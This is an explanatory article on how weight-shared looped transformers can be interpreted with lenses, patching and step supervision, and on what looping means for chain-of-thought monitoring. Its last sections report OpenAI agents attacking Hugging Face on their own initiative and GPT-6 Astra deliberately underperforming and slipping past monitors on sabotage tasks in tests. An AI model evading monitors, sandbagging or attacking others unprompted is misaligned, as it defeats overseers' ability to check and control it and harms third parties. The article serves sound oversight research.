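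Shared weights could make features easier to interpret because there are fewer distinct layers to understand. A 4⊗6 model runs four layers six times, so an analyst who understands those four layers understands all 24 layers of its effective depth. If the layers work the same way in every loop, a feature found in one loop should mean the same thing in the others. And if training stops the model after varying numbers of loops, the state has to stay in a form that the output layer can read, so a researcher could read it too.

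Shared weights could make features harder to interpret because a layer's effect depends on the state it receives as well as on its weights. The state changes from loop to loop, so the same weights may perform different computations. A direction that represents Italy in the second loop might mean something else in the third, and the analyst would then have to interpret each loop separately.

### Fewer weights, but as many states

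A 4⊗6 model, which applies four layers six times, has few weights to analyse but still produces 24 hidden states for each token, as many as a model with 24 separate layers. Lenses, probes and patches all work on hidden states, so sharing weights saves a researcher little work unless a tool fitted in one loop also works in the others.

### Reusing a lens in another loop

Wang and Reid first treated Ouro-2.6B as a single network of 192 layers and fitted their Jacobian lens to its final state, as they would for an untied model. Through this lens, the first three loops seemed to contain only punctuation. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, they could read "Italy" in the second loop for the prompt about the currency of the boot-shaped country.

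Italy was also readable in the third loop, but a linear map from the second loop's states to the third's preserved only about a tenth of the concept's expected strength, compared with 27 to 46 percent for the state as a whole. Wang and Reid attribute the loss to Ouro's training, which applies the output layer at the end of every loop. They say each loop puts its conclusions into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop converts them back in a way that a linear map cannot reproduce. Distance alone does not explain the loss, because a map across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B preserved Italy, and the Ouro maps covered 32 to 60 layers.

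In Huginn, a lens works only in the one or two iterations before the state it targets. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, Tokyo ranked first at iterations 2 and 3 with a lens aimed at iteration 4, at iteration 7 with one aimed at iteration 8, and at iterations 14 and 15 with one aimed at the model's final state. The concept was present throughout, but no single lens detected it at all of these iterations.

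Huginn seems to regenerate such concepts in each iteration instead of carrying them forward. When Wang and Reid stopped supplying the prompt from iteration 8 onwards, the answer's median rank worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration and then to about 40,000, no better than chance.

Because the lenses have a short range, using only four of them also made Huginn seem to accumulate readable concepts over its iterations. This apparent growth came from the uneven distances between the states and the lens targets. With a lens for every iteration, the number of readable concepts stayed roughly level from the early iterations until the coda.

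The evidence so far favours the view that shared weights make features harder to interpret. But Wang and Reid found that the lenses themselves were very similar from loop to loop, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lenses are identical apart from scale.

| Pair of lens maps | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn |
|---|---|---|
| Different loops, same distance from their own targets | 0.885 | 0.9991 |
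| Different loops, different distances | 0.716 | 0.43 |
| Random pairs | 0.555 | not given |

A researcher can fit a lens in one Huginn iteration and reuse it in the others, as long as the distance to the target stays the same. In Ouro, lenses from different iterations match more closely than chance, but not exactly.

The similarity disappears when every map measures the effect on Ouro's final output. Maps for the same layer in different loops are then no more alike than maps for any two layers (0.676 against 0.711). A direction therefore has a fairly stable effect across loops on the end of its own loop, but its effect on the final answer depends on which loop it is in.

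*Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) provides related evidence from pretrained models converted to looped models. The outputs of a given group of layers were far more similar across loops than they were to the outputs of other groups.

Neither comparison rules out differences on individual prompts. Wang and Reid's maps are averages over 1,000 short texts, so two loops could have the same average effect but different effects on a particular prompt.

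### What the output layer can read

Lu and colleagues found that the logit lens and the coda lens disagreed at other layers of Huginn's block as well as the last. The table shows the five highest-ranked tokens in one of their arithmetic examples.

| Layer of the block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

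Over 100 questions, the logit lens produced many numbers at the first and second layers and almost none at the fourth, while the coda lens did the reverse. But in ordinary language models, the logit lens usually shows an early guess that improves smoothly with depth.

This disagreement is between layers. The same pattern recurred in every iteration, so a researcher who has found the right lens for a layer can use it in every iteration. Following a concept through the four layers of a single iteration is harder because the appropriate lens changes.

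Huginn's design may explain part of the pattern. The coda always follows the loop, so the coda must be able to use the fourth layer's state, but the output layer doesn't need to be able to decode it directly. Lu and colleagues add that the fourth layer must also feed the next iteration, which may give its states an unusual form.

Wang and Reid's result is hard to reconcile with this. On eight chat prompts, the logit lens's top-ranked token matched the token Huginn produced next at 15 to 25 percent of positions, at nearly every depth of the loop. The probability the lens gave to Huginn's next token peaked at the fourth layer, where Lu and colleagues had found unrelated words. The two studies used different prompts, and Lu and colleagues read only the last position, but neither study tested whether these differences explain the conflicting results.

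In Ouro, the same lens matched the next token at 64 to 71 percent of positions at the ends of loops, but only 1 to 7 percent in mid-loop. In the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B, it matched at no more than 9 percent of positions. Wang and Reid suggest that training at varying depths keeps Huginn's states weakly readable throughout, while Ouro's training makes its states highly readable at the points where it applied the output layer.

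If so, the benefit comes from how developers train the output layer and doesn't require weight sharing, since a developer could also attach an output layer at several depths of an untied model. To separate the effect of training from that of looping, researchers need models that differ in as little else as possible.

### When a memorised fact becomes readable

Massoli and colleagues trained such models on biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 invented people. Each person had a birth city, university, employer, major and birth date, all chosen at random so that the models could not infer them from the name. The models looped a block of 11 layers four or eight times, and the researchers trained five copies for each combination of dataset size and loop count.

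They measured how well a tuned lens could predict a fact after t loops, in bits:

M(t) = H_0 − CE(t), with H_0 = log_2 K.

Here K is the number of equally likely values, and CE(t) is the average of −log_2 p, where p is the probability the lens assigns to the correct value. With 200 possible cities, H_0 is 7.64 bits. A lens scores 0 if it assigns the right city a probability of 1/200, 6.64 if it assigns 1/2, and 7.64 if it assigns 1. A negative score is worse than assigning every city the same probability.

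The number of people the model had memorised barely affected its final scores, but it did affect how many loops it needed to reach them. The table gives the number of loops needed to reach 95 percent of the final score, interpolated between loops.

| People memorised | Model with 4 loops | Model with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1.99 | 3.86 |
| 50,000 | 2.98 | 5.53 |
| 100,000 | 3.77 | 6.73 |

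Answering these questions takes one lookup, but the models spread it over two to nearly seven loops. Models with eight loops took almost twice as many as models with four. The small models that follow chains of facts often make more than one hop per loop, so a loop can contain less than one step or more than one.

From the first loop, the states differed strongly depending on which person the question was about. Differences based on the correct answer appeared later and remained smaller. For people who were not in the training data, the states still differed by person but never by the correct answer. Early loops in these models therefore mostly represent the question, and later loops add the answer.

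To test whether the delay was unavoidable, Massoli and colleagues trained eight further models with feedback after every loop. In all eight, facts were almost fully readable after the first loop, within 0.02 bits of the final score. Matching models with feedback only at the end needed 2.0 to 6.8 loops to reach 95 percent of their final scores. Weight sharing therefore does not make the delay unavoidable. The experiment does not show how much the feedback alone contributed, because the new models also had a separate normalisation step for each loop's output and there was only one run of each.

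It also shows that an output layer can give confident answers that are almost always wrong when it is used in loops where training never applied it. The researchers tested models that had memorised information about 100,000 people with feedback only after the final loop. They stopped each model at the first loop where the output layer gave its own answer an average probability of at least 50 percent. The models stopped after 1.2 to 1.3 loops on average. The four-loop model was then right 4 percent of the time and the eight-loop model 1 percent, compared with about 80 percent when all loops ran.

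### Equal depth or equal parameter count

Massoli and colleagues' untied models allow both fair comparisons. Some had the same width and number of layers in sequence as a looped model, but several times as many weights. Others had the same depth but were narrower, so that they had roughly as many weights as the looped model. A third group applied the 11-layer block once. The table shows where a tuned lens reached half its final score, as a share of each model's depth and, in brackets, as a number of layers.

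| Model | Weights, without embeddings | 50,000 people | 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 layers looped 4 times | 4.89 million | 40% (18) | 65% (29) |
| 44 separate layers, same width | 19.6 million | 82% (36) | 81% (36) |
| 44 separate layers, narrower | 4.92 million | 97% (43) | 97% (43) |
| 11 layers applied once | 4.89 million | 83% (9) | 92% (10) |

Facts become readable earlier in the looped model than in either untied model of equal depth. The comparison with the same block applied once depends on how depth is measured. Facts become readable after a smaller fraction of the looped model's total layers, but after about two to three times as many layers.

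The advantage also depends on the threshold. With 100,000 people, the equal-width untied model reached 95 percent of its final score at 95 percent of its depth, compared with 96 percent for the four-loop model and 84 percent for the eight-loop model. Small differences mean little, because the untied figures come from single training runs and the looped figures are interpolated between loop ends.

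The pattern at equal depth agrees with Sesodia and colleagues' results on graph-walking models. Intermediate nodes became readable over the loops of a looped model, but only in the last few layers of an untied one. Weight sharing may prevent a model from confining all retrieval to dedicated late layers, since the same layers also run early. Both results come from small models trained on a single task.

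No comparison between pretrained models is as well controlled. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, close to Huginn's 68 at 16 iterations, but it has almost eight times as many parameters and a different training recipe, so differences between the two cannot be attributed to weight sharing.

### The same weights doing different jobs

The linear maps that made Wu and colleagues' frozen block follow either one link or two bear directly on whether shared weights can change jobs. With F for the block and J for a map, the extra loop computes

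h_(t+1) = F(J(h_t)).

Without a map, the loop followed one link in 48.2 percent of cases. Wu and colleagues then studied how the block produces different moves from different starting states.

An attention head's output is αV, where the pattern α sets how much each position draws from every other position and the values V are the content at those positions. The researchers could therefore copy the pattern from one run into another while keeping the second run's values.

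Suppose the first run has reached node C, which links to D in its graph. The second run has reached A, which links to B, but its graph also contains a link from C to E. If the head's attention pattern determines which link the model looks up, copying that pattern from the first run into the second should make the second run look up C in its own graph and answer E. Copying the head's whole output should make it answer D instead. The second run answered E in 77.8 percent of pattern copies and D in 80.9 percent of output copies.

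They repeated the test on Ouro-2.6B after lightly fine-tuning it on sentences in which people pass a letter from one to another. Copying attention patterns in 16 selected heads gave the predicted answer in 71.1 percent of cases, and copying outputs did so in 93.8 percent. On 256 questions about eight transfers, the frozen model got none right on its own and 251 right with J. Copying only the attention patterns from the runs with J gave 248 correct answers.

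Finally, they exchanged attention patterns between runs that followed one link and runs that followed two. Using two-link patterns in the one-link runs raised the share of two-link answers from 0.1 to 65.9 percent, and the reverse exchange raised the share of one-link answers from 0.5 to 78.5 percent. The attention pattern therefore largely determines how many links the loop follows.

J does not seem able to add arbitrary new skills to a block. In models trained to predict each node along the walk, J could make an extra loop follow one link 100 percent of the time, but two links only 13.2 percent of the time. In models trained only on the final node, it succeeded 66.5 percent of the time with one link and 50.5 percent with two. The control also weakened with repetition, and using the one-link map three times in a row led to the right node 56.3 percent of the time.

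These results support the premise that shared weights can do different jobs, with two qualifications. Wu and colleagues chose the three graph models for the attention tests because the models' outputs already advanced at both speeds. J is an artificial addition, so its success shows what the block can do, but not how often the block's job changes in ordinary use.

A feature or head can also produce a different result without changing its meaning. In the example with C, the head fetches whatever its pattern points to in both runs, and only the target differs. Olszowiec and colleagues found that heads keep their roles from loop to loop, based on eight statistics describing where each head in the block's last layer attended. They divided the change in a head's profile across loops by the typical difference between two heads, so 0 means a fixed role and 1 means no lasting identity. The ratio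 ranged from 0.02 in Rec-OLMo to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B.

About half of the movement was a drift common to all heads, and removing it lowered Ouro-1.4B's ratio to 0.24. The remaining movement in the Ouro models was nearly the same on every prompt, so a researcher could in principle measure it once and correct for it. But these statistics are too coarse to reveal that a head had switched from looking up one fact to looking up another.

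Some looped designs show larger changes. Olszowiec and colleagues cite looped vision transformers whose heads take on different roles in different loops. In *SpiralFormer* (2026), whose loops process text at resolutions from coarse to fine, the changes in attention are concentrated in particular heads. That schedule gives each loop a different input, so the result is weaker evidence about plain loops such as Ouro's.

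### Features learned across loops

Researchers could test more directly whether features keep their meaning across loops by learning the features from the hidden states of every loop. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each hidden state from only a few of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a crosscoder learns one such set for several layers together, so that a single feature can persist or change across them. A crosscoder trained on the same layer in every loop could show which features the loops share.

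No published study appears to have trained either tool across the loops of a looped language model. Zhang and colleagues note that feature-level circuit tracing, which maps how some features give rise to others, has been extended to diffusion transformers but not to loops with shared weights. Some circuit-style studies analyze small looped models without using learned features. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), for example, combines attention maps with decoding and interventions.

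The nearest substitute is a concept inventory that Wang and Reid built from their lens directions. It reconstructs each hidden state from up to 25 directions, each belonging to one vocabulary token. They used it on a question that asked what currency the boot-shaped country had before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the Italian lira. Over the four loops, the number of places where Italy appeared rose from 177 to 390, while "euro" peaked at 259 in the second loop, then fell to 188.

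This gives a readable account of how one answer forms over several loops, but the inventory includes only concepts that a single token can name. In Qwen, its directions explained 4.3 percent of the variation in the hidden states. Its labels also come from the lens, so it cannot show that a direction means something different in another loop.

A crosscoder experiment would need an untied model of equal depth for comparison, because features in ordinary models can also keep nearly the same direction over many consecutive layers. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that the features of a standard crosscoder depend on only one or two layers on average, even when their weights are spread evenly over all layers. A researcher who judged by the weights could therefore conclude that a feature serves every loop when it depends on only one. A better test of whether a feature's meaning is shared would be to change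 it in each loop separately and check whether the effect is the same.

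## Training loops to follow written steps

Suppose a model trained only on final answers is solving 2*3+1, and it holds a 6 after its first loop and a 7 after its second. That reveals something about how the model solves the problem. If its developers had trained the first loop to output 6, the same observation would show only that the training worked. Small models can develop ordered intermediate results without such training, but pretrained models show little sign of them, and some researchers have tried to train loops to match written steps. A model trained to produce the 6 still may not use it to compute the final answer.

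### Three training signals

Let ℓ_t(y) be the error when the output layer reads the state after loop t and the correct output is y. For a model with N loops, an answer a and written steps y_1, …, y_N that end with a, developers can choose among three losses:

- final-loop loss: ℓ_N(a)
- every-loop loss: ℓ_1(a) + … + ℓ_N(a)
- step loss: ℓ_1(y_1) + … + ℓ_N(y_N)

When a model computes 2*3+1 in two loops, the final-loop loss does not constrain the state after loop 1. The every-loop loss is lowest if loop 1 already gives 7, and the step loss is lowest if loop 1 gives 6, the result of 2*3.

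Under the final-loop loss, a model that recalls the answer scores as well as one that works it out. Extra loops can still affect which method a model learns. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026), looped models trained only on outcomes reached their best accuracy on familiar kinds of problem with about two loops, but their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds kept improving up to about 36 loops.

Wu and colleagues trained some of their graph-walking models with a step loss, which set the node t links from the start as the target for loop t. They trained five pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same initial weights and training data, but one received feedback only on the final node. The step loss seems to have fixed the pace at one link per loop, since an inserted linear map could rarely speed up the step-trained models to two links per loop but did so more often with the others.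 The additional losses also changed the overall size of the training signal, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the step targets.

Step supervision can also be used without a loop. Sesodia and colleagues found that supervising the intermediate layers of an untied model was another way to get it to learn their graph task.

A fixed schedule of one step per loop can work poorly when some steps need more computation than others. *TraceViT* (2026), which trains looped models on visual puzzles, uses a looser schedule. Each loop may stay on the current step or advance to the next, and the last loop must match the finished output. This rewards the model for producing subresults in order, without fixing which loop produces each one.

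None of these losses tests whether the network uses one step's result to compute the next. The idle-6 network, which forms a 6 and then computes 7 from the prompt rather than from the 6, would score perfectly on the step loss. Having a 6 available may make it easier to learn to add 1 to it, but a loop with enough layers could also redo the whole sum.

### Answering in the first loop

In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) compared the final-loop and every-loop losses on ordinary text. Their larger model has 129 million parameters and loops a stack of 12 layers four times. The table shows its perplexity (lower is better).

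| Loss | Penalty on the length of the state | After loop 1 | After loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final loop | No | 250 | 4.66 |
| Every loop | No | 4.98 | 4.97 |
| Every loop | Yes | 4.67 | 4.53 |

With the plain every-loop loss, the last three loops contributed almost nothing. Sharma and Vu trace part of the problem to what they call a readout blind spot. Before the output layer reads a hidden state, a normalisation step divides the state by its length, so the loss at that loop depends only on the state's direction. But the next loop starts from the undivided state H and adds an update b to it:

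H_(t+1) = H_t + b_t.

The vector's length therefore carries over from loop to loop, and the immediate loss does not limit it. In these models, it averaged about 56,000 after four loops. An update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, so later loops barely changed the prediction.

Penalising the states' length brought the average down to 22 and made the later loops useful again. Removing the normalisation before the output layer had a similar effect. The growth in length seems unnecessary, because resetting each state to its length after loop 1 hardly changed the error.

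Controlling the length did not remove the incentive to answer early. The penalised model improved little after loop 1, by which point it matched what the final-loop model achieved in four loops. Sharma and Vu also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with Ouro's architecture, which prevents the drift by normalising the state between loops. Early in training, its perplexity was 888 after one loop and 884 after four. In the biography experiments described earlier, every-loop supervision likewise made facts readable after the first loop. A model may gain little on ordinary text from using 48 layers instead of 12, so these results do not show what would happen on problems that need more steps than one loop can perform.

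A step loss applied through the output layer trains only what affects that layer's output. It therefore does not directly train anything in the hidden state that affects the next loop but not the current readout. Sharma and Vu studied one such quantity, length, and leave others to future work.

### Written steps in parallel blocks

Fan and colleagues tie written steps to positions instead of loops. Their method, LOTUS, starts from an ordinary pretrained model and inserts six blocks of latent positions between the question and the answer. In the larger models, each block has 25 positions, which makes 150 in all. The whole model then runs repeatedly over these positions, with access to the question, for six iterations:

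h^(t) = f(E + h^(t−1), question),

where E is a set of learned starting vectors and h^(t) the states at the latent positions after iteration t.

The step loss applies only after the last iteration. The output layer reads all 150 positions at once, and position j of block i should give token j of written step i. A second loss trains the model to produce the answer from the same hidden states. The model never feeds the decoded steps back in as tokens, and at inference it doesn't decode them at all.

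LOTUS resembles the hidden scratchpad in the proof about written steps, but that construction fills one position per loop. In LOTUS, each block corresponds by design to the step with the same number, but every loop refines all the blocks, so no loop corresponds to a particular step.

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 385,000 math problems with worked solutions. The models had already learned to write out the steps, and training replaced these with latent blocks one at a time. The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K.

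| Starting model | Direct answer | Written steps | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 19.1 | 42.7 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 58.4 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | 71.5 | 70.0 |

Adding a loss from CODI raised the largest model's score to 70.6. The reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds with LOTUS, compared with 339 for the written steps. When the training solutions used full sentences instead of short equations, accuracy was almost identical (68.1 percent against 68.4) and LOTUS was nearly seven times as fast in that phase.

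Matching steps to loops as well as to blocks had no consistent effect on accuracy. Applying the step loss during the loop instead of after it lowered accuracy from 70.0 to 68.2 percent. Another version used a separate decoder during training, which read block 1 after loop 1, block 2 after loop 2, and so on. It scored 69.9 percent, compared with 68.4 percent when the decoder read all the blocks at the end.

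The 3B model scored 22.7 percent when stopped after one loop and 55.0 percent after three, so the loops matter a great deal. But the model was trained to answer after six, and Fan and colleagues do not report whether problems with more steps need more loops.

### What the LOTUS blocks contain

To see what the blocks contained, Fan and colleagues applied the output layer to the final latent states on the GSM8K test questions. The top-ranked token matched the reference solution 70.9 percent of the time. Some of the mismatches were valid alternatives. In one problem, a woman has 16 eggs, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The reference solution computes 16-3-4=9 and then 9*2=18. The model's first three blocks decoded to 3+4=7, 16-7=9 and 9*2=18. The fourth contained the false equation 18*2=18, but the model still answered 18.

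On 341 training questions, the researchers also looked for numbers that belonged to a valid solution the model had not trained on. About 64 percent of these numbers appeared among the top five tokens at some latent position, and they were far more probable than numbers from other questions. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that the latent states represent alternative chains of reasoning. A stricter control would use numbers produced by combining the question's own figures in ways that don't help solve it. If a driver covers 12 kilometres an hour for two hours a day, 24 belongs to a valid solution, but a model that multiplies the question's numbers indiscriminately would also produce 24.

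These tests establish that the steps are readable, but Fan and colleagues did not test whether replacing a latent step changed the answer. Other results suggest caution about assuming that the answer depends on readable steps. A 3B model with the same looped design, trained only on the answer loss, solved 63.3 percent of problems, although the reference token ranked first at only 9.4 percent of positions. Most of the gain over direct answering therefore came without steps that the output layer could read. That model was initialized from one that wrote out its steps, so it may have stored them in a form the output layer could not read.

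In one problem, a correct chain ending in 18 appeared in the last block, but the model answered 30. A correct chain in the latent states evidently does not guarantee a matching answer.

A patching test could use a version of the egg problem with 17 eggs, in which the second block should contain 10 instead of 9 and the answer should be 20 instead of 18. If the original run uses the 9 to compute its answer, replacing it with the 10 from the new run should change that answer to 20. Several blocks already contain 18 by the end of the loop, so the experimenter would have to make the change earlier and hold it in place.

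### A readable entity that the next loop cannot use

*DiscoLoop* shows directly how a subresult can be readable and still not serve its purpose. The researchers built two sets of facts, each with 500 invented entities. They trained a two-loop model on every individual fact, but included two-hop questions about the first set only. The model received feedback only on its final output.

The model answered 71.1 percent of new questions about the first set but 8.3 percent about the second. Yet in both cases, after the first loop, the output layer gave the correct bridge entity a probability of essentially 1 at the position of the first relation. The model could also retrieve any single fact in one loop, so it had stored the facts needed for the second hop.

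The problem was the form in which the shared block received the bridge entity. For a single-fact question, the block received the entity as a token embedding. In the second loop of a two-hop question, it received a hidden state whose cosine similarity to that embedding was only about 0.3. Training had never required the block to work from such a state for entities in the second set.

The researchers tested this explanation without retraining. Between the two loops, they mixed the state h at that position with the embedding of its own top-ranked token b:

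new h = (1 − α) · h + α · embedding(b).

With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3 to 25.9 percent. At about α = 0.5, it approached 100 percent on both sets. The intervention adds no information from outside the model, because b comes from the state itself. It shows that the second loop can use the entity once the entity is in a familiar form. The researchers could have tested whether the answer follows whatever entity is there by inserting a different entity's embedding and checking for that entity's answer.

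They then built the correction into a new architecture, also called DiscoLoop. After each loop except the last, it averages the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and adds the result to the hidden state. The construction in the proof about written steps also re-embeds a token after every loop, but only DiscoLoop keeps the full hidden state as well.

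DiscoLoop reached nearly perfect accuracy on both sets of facts. When the facts and questions were written in English, it reached about 95 percent on the second set, where the plain looped model failed. On three-hop questions about the second set, it reached roughly 65 percent, while the plain model stayed near zero. The gains in general language modelling were much smaller. In 440-million-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 49.3 to 50.5. The researchers didn't examine whether those models' loops held reasoning steps.

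DiscoLoop is trained with a loss on the final loop and has no target entity for loop 1. Its architecture makes a token-like intermediate result easier to use, and the model learns to produce and use that result from the final-loop loss. A loss on every loop may have interfered with this learning. Early in training, the looped models memorised the training questions and answered them in the first loop. That ability collapsed just as accuracy on new questions jumped, and an every-loop loss would have penalised the collapse.

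### Where CODI takes shortcuts

*CODI* (2025) trains one model in two modes. In one, the model writes out the steps, and in the other, it produces a few continuous vectors before answering. An additional loss makes the hidden states of the two modes similar at a single position just before the answer. No vector is trained to match a written step. The model produces the vectors one after another, like written tokens, rather than by looping.

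Liang and Pan trained a small CODI model on chains of the form

s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50),

where "mod 50" means keeping the remainder after division by 50. The patching described earlier showed that, on two-step problems, the model used the subresult s_2 from the first two latent positions. Blocking the answer position from attending to the latent positions and the markers around them cut accuracy to 3.8 percent.

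The model carried out the second step at the answer position, however, rather than in the latent positions. It copied the last input, x_3, directly to the answer position and combined it there with s_2. When Liang and Pan corrupted x_3, restoring the latent states repaired none of the errors, but restoring the state at the answer position after the second of the model's three layers repaired all of them.

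Arithmetic modulo 50 helps explain why only the last one or two subresults were reliably readable on chains of four or more steps. Multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders, so many differences between earlier values no longer affect the result. About 59 percent of the possible multipliers share a factor with 50 and therefore give some different values the same remainder. Kohli and colleagues' small looped models exploited a similar weakness in their first dataset, where different paths led to the same entities.

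When the modulus is a prime such as 41, multiplication by any nonzero value is reversible, and the answer generally depends on the whole chain. In this case, accuracy fell sharply, and the latent positions no longer represented even the last subresult. Liang and Pan found the same contrast in a task without arithmetic, where they could control how often an operation merged different states. On 31-step problems modulo 50, the model represented only the last subresults, even when it had 20 latent positions instead of one.

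When Liang and Pan removed the loss that aligns the two modes, the late subresults remained. When they also stopped training the model to write out its steps, the subresults disappeared. Learning to write a chain of thought can therefore put parts of it into a model's hidden states, even if no loss assigns those parts to particular positions. This may not carry over to large looped models. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking was also trained on written reasoning, but Wang and Reid found its hidden concepts no easier to swap than those of the original model.

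## What the answer means for auditing a model's reasoning

AI developers check what their models are doing partly by reading their chains of thought. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*).

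Reading a model's chain of thought to audit its reasoning works partly because ordinary transformers need text for long calculations. Only a written token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) argues that a model must therefore write out some of its reasoning when a task has enough dependent steps.

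A loop feeds results back to the start of the block without writing any text. If a model works out 2*3+1 in text, an auditor can read the 6, but if it does so in a loop, the auditor has to find the 6 in the hidden state and check that later computation uses it. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, all else being equal, until interpretability methods offer similar insight.

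### The case of GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a blog post from the next day, the report said the method was similar to Huginn's and that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible.

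Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied a few hours later that the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, had a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That statement does not establish whether the models loop, or how many times. Raschka thinks Astra probably does loop, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit the description. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

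GPT-4 dates from 2023, so comparing Astra with it does not show how Astra differs from the models just before it. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, consider it plausible that those models were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

Astra still writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI monitors it. Some looped models, such as Ouro-Thinking, also write out their reasoning, so Kahn's description of looped transformers as producing no text except the final answer isn't true of all of them.

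OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and reported the same day that it was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning in text that looked unrelated. It stresses that the findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

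The overview does not mention looping, and no public evidence appears to show that looping caused the decline. Pachocki had already written that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Raschka notes that Astra's system card links the decline mostly to shorter, less informative chains, which a more capable model might write because it makes fewer mistakes. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. OpenAI could test whether looping contributed by training similar models with and without a loop and giving them the same monitoring tests.

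### Opaque serial depth

In his reply, Pachocki assumes that depth is what matters for oversight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed a measure of it in March 2026, called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one interpretable point and the next.

To calculate it, they treat the model as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each. They mark the points that people can read, such as the prompt and the written tokens. For each such point u, they consider the circuits C that compute u from the interpretable points before it:

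opaque serial depth = max_u min_C (longest path in C).

The formula uses the minimum depth because circuits of different depths can compute the same function, like the two ways of composing eight permutations. A limit on circuit size excludes huge tables that list the answer to every input. Finding the minimum is rarely feasible, so researchers calculate the depth of one good circuit, which gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models, which have no loops, Brown-Cohen and colleagues found upper bounds ranging from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest.

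When a model writes a 1,000-token chain of thought, this figure stays at the depth of one forward pass because every token can be interpreted. If the model instead passed on hidden states that nobody could interpret, the figure would be 1,000 times as large.

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, keep this definition almost unchanged but set a stricter rule for what counts as interpretable. Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point. Developers must not have added outputs without such an origin, or modified the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. For an ordinary transformer, the resulting measure, NLS depth, is roughly

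layers · (4⌈log_2 d⌉ + ⌈log_2 S⌉ + 17),

where d is the width of the hidden state and S is the length of the text in tokens. For a looped transformer, it is the depth of one iteration times the number of iterations.

Suppose d is 8,192 and S is 131,072. Each layer then contributes 4·13 + 17 + 17 = 86.

| Model | Layers stored | Layers run per token | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, applied once | 60 | 60 | 5,160 |
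| 60 layers, looped twice | 60 | 120 | 10,320 |
| 120 separate layers | 120 | 120 | 10,320 |
| 60 layers, looped 20 times | 60 | 1,200 | 103,200 |

The twice-looped model and the untied 120-layer model have the same effective depth and the same NLS depth. By this measure, sharing weights doesn't affect how easy a model is to oversee.

A high figure shows only that a model has room for long hidden computations. By the same formula, Huginn reading a text of 4,096 tokens has a depth of about 10,700 at 32 iterations and about 83,000 at 256. But when it solved math problems without writing out steps, it was no more accurate at 256 iterations than at 32. A low figure does not guarantee a legible chain of thought, because training can garble a model's writing. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately ignore this effect so that developers can calculate the measure before training begins. They recommend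 using the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability.

### When a loop state would count as interpretable

The depth of 10,320 for the model looped twice is based on the assumption that nobody can interpret the state between its loops. It would fall to 5,160 if that state counted as an interpretable point, so the measurement depends on whether iterations hold recognisable reasoning steps.

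Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether an intermediate state is interpretable. One is to test whether people can use the information in it to answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to ask what training optimised the state for, because a state that has to imitate human text is more likely to make sense to people. They leave open whether hidden states passed between steps could count as interpretable, and mention the logit lens as a possible way to read them.

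Ouro partly meets the second condition, since its training applied the output layer after every loop. But training also shaped each state to be useful to the next loop, which does not necessarily make the state readable to a person. Under Sheffield and colleagues' stricter rule, neither Ouro's states nor Huginn's would qualify, however well a lens decoded them, because they are not tokens and training directly adjusts them to be useful to later layers.

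The stricter rule is well justified because a readable subresult is not enough to make the hidden state an interpretable bottleneck. A model that writes a 6 passes on only the 6. When a lens reads a 6 between two loops, the model also passes on the rest of the hidden state, which may carry reasoning that the lens does not show.

The model in the proof about written steps is an exception, because only one token from each loop affects later steps. An auditor could record those tokens and read them like a written chain. Huginn, Ouro and DiscoLoop don't have this restriction.

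### The fear of many more loops

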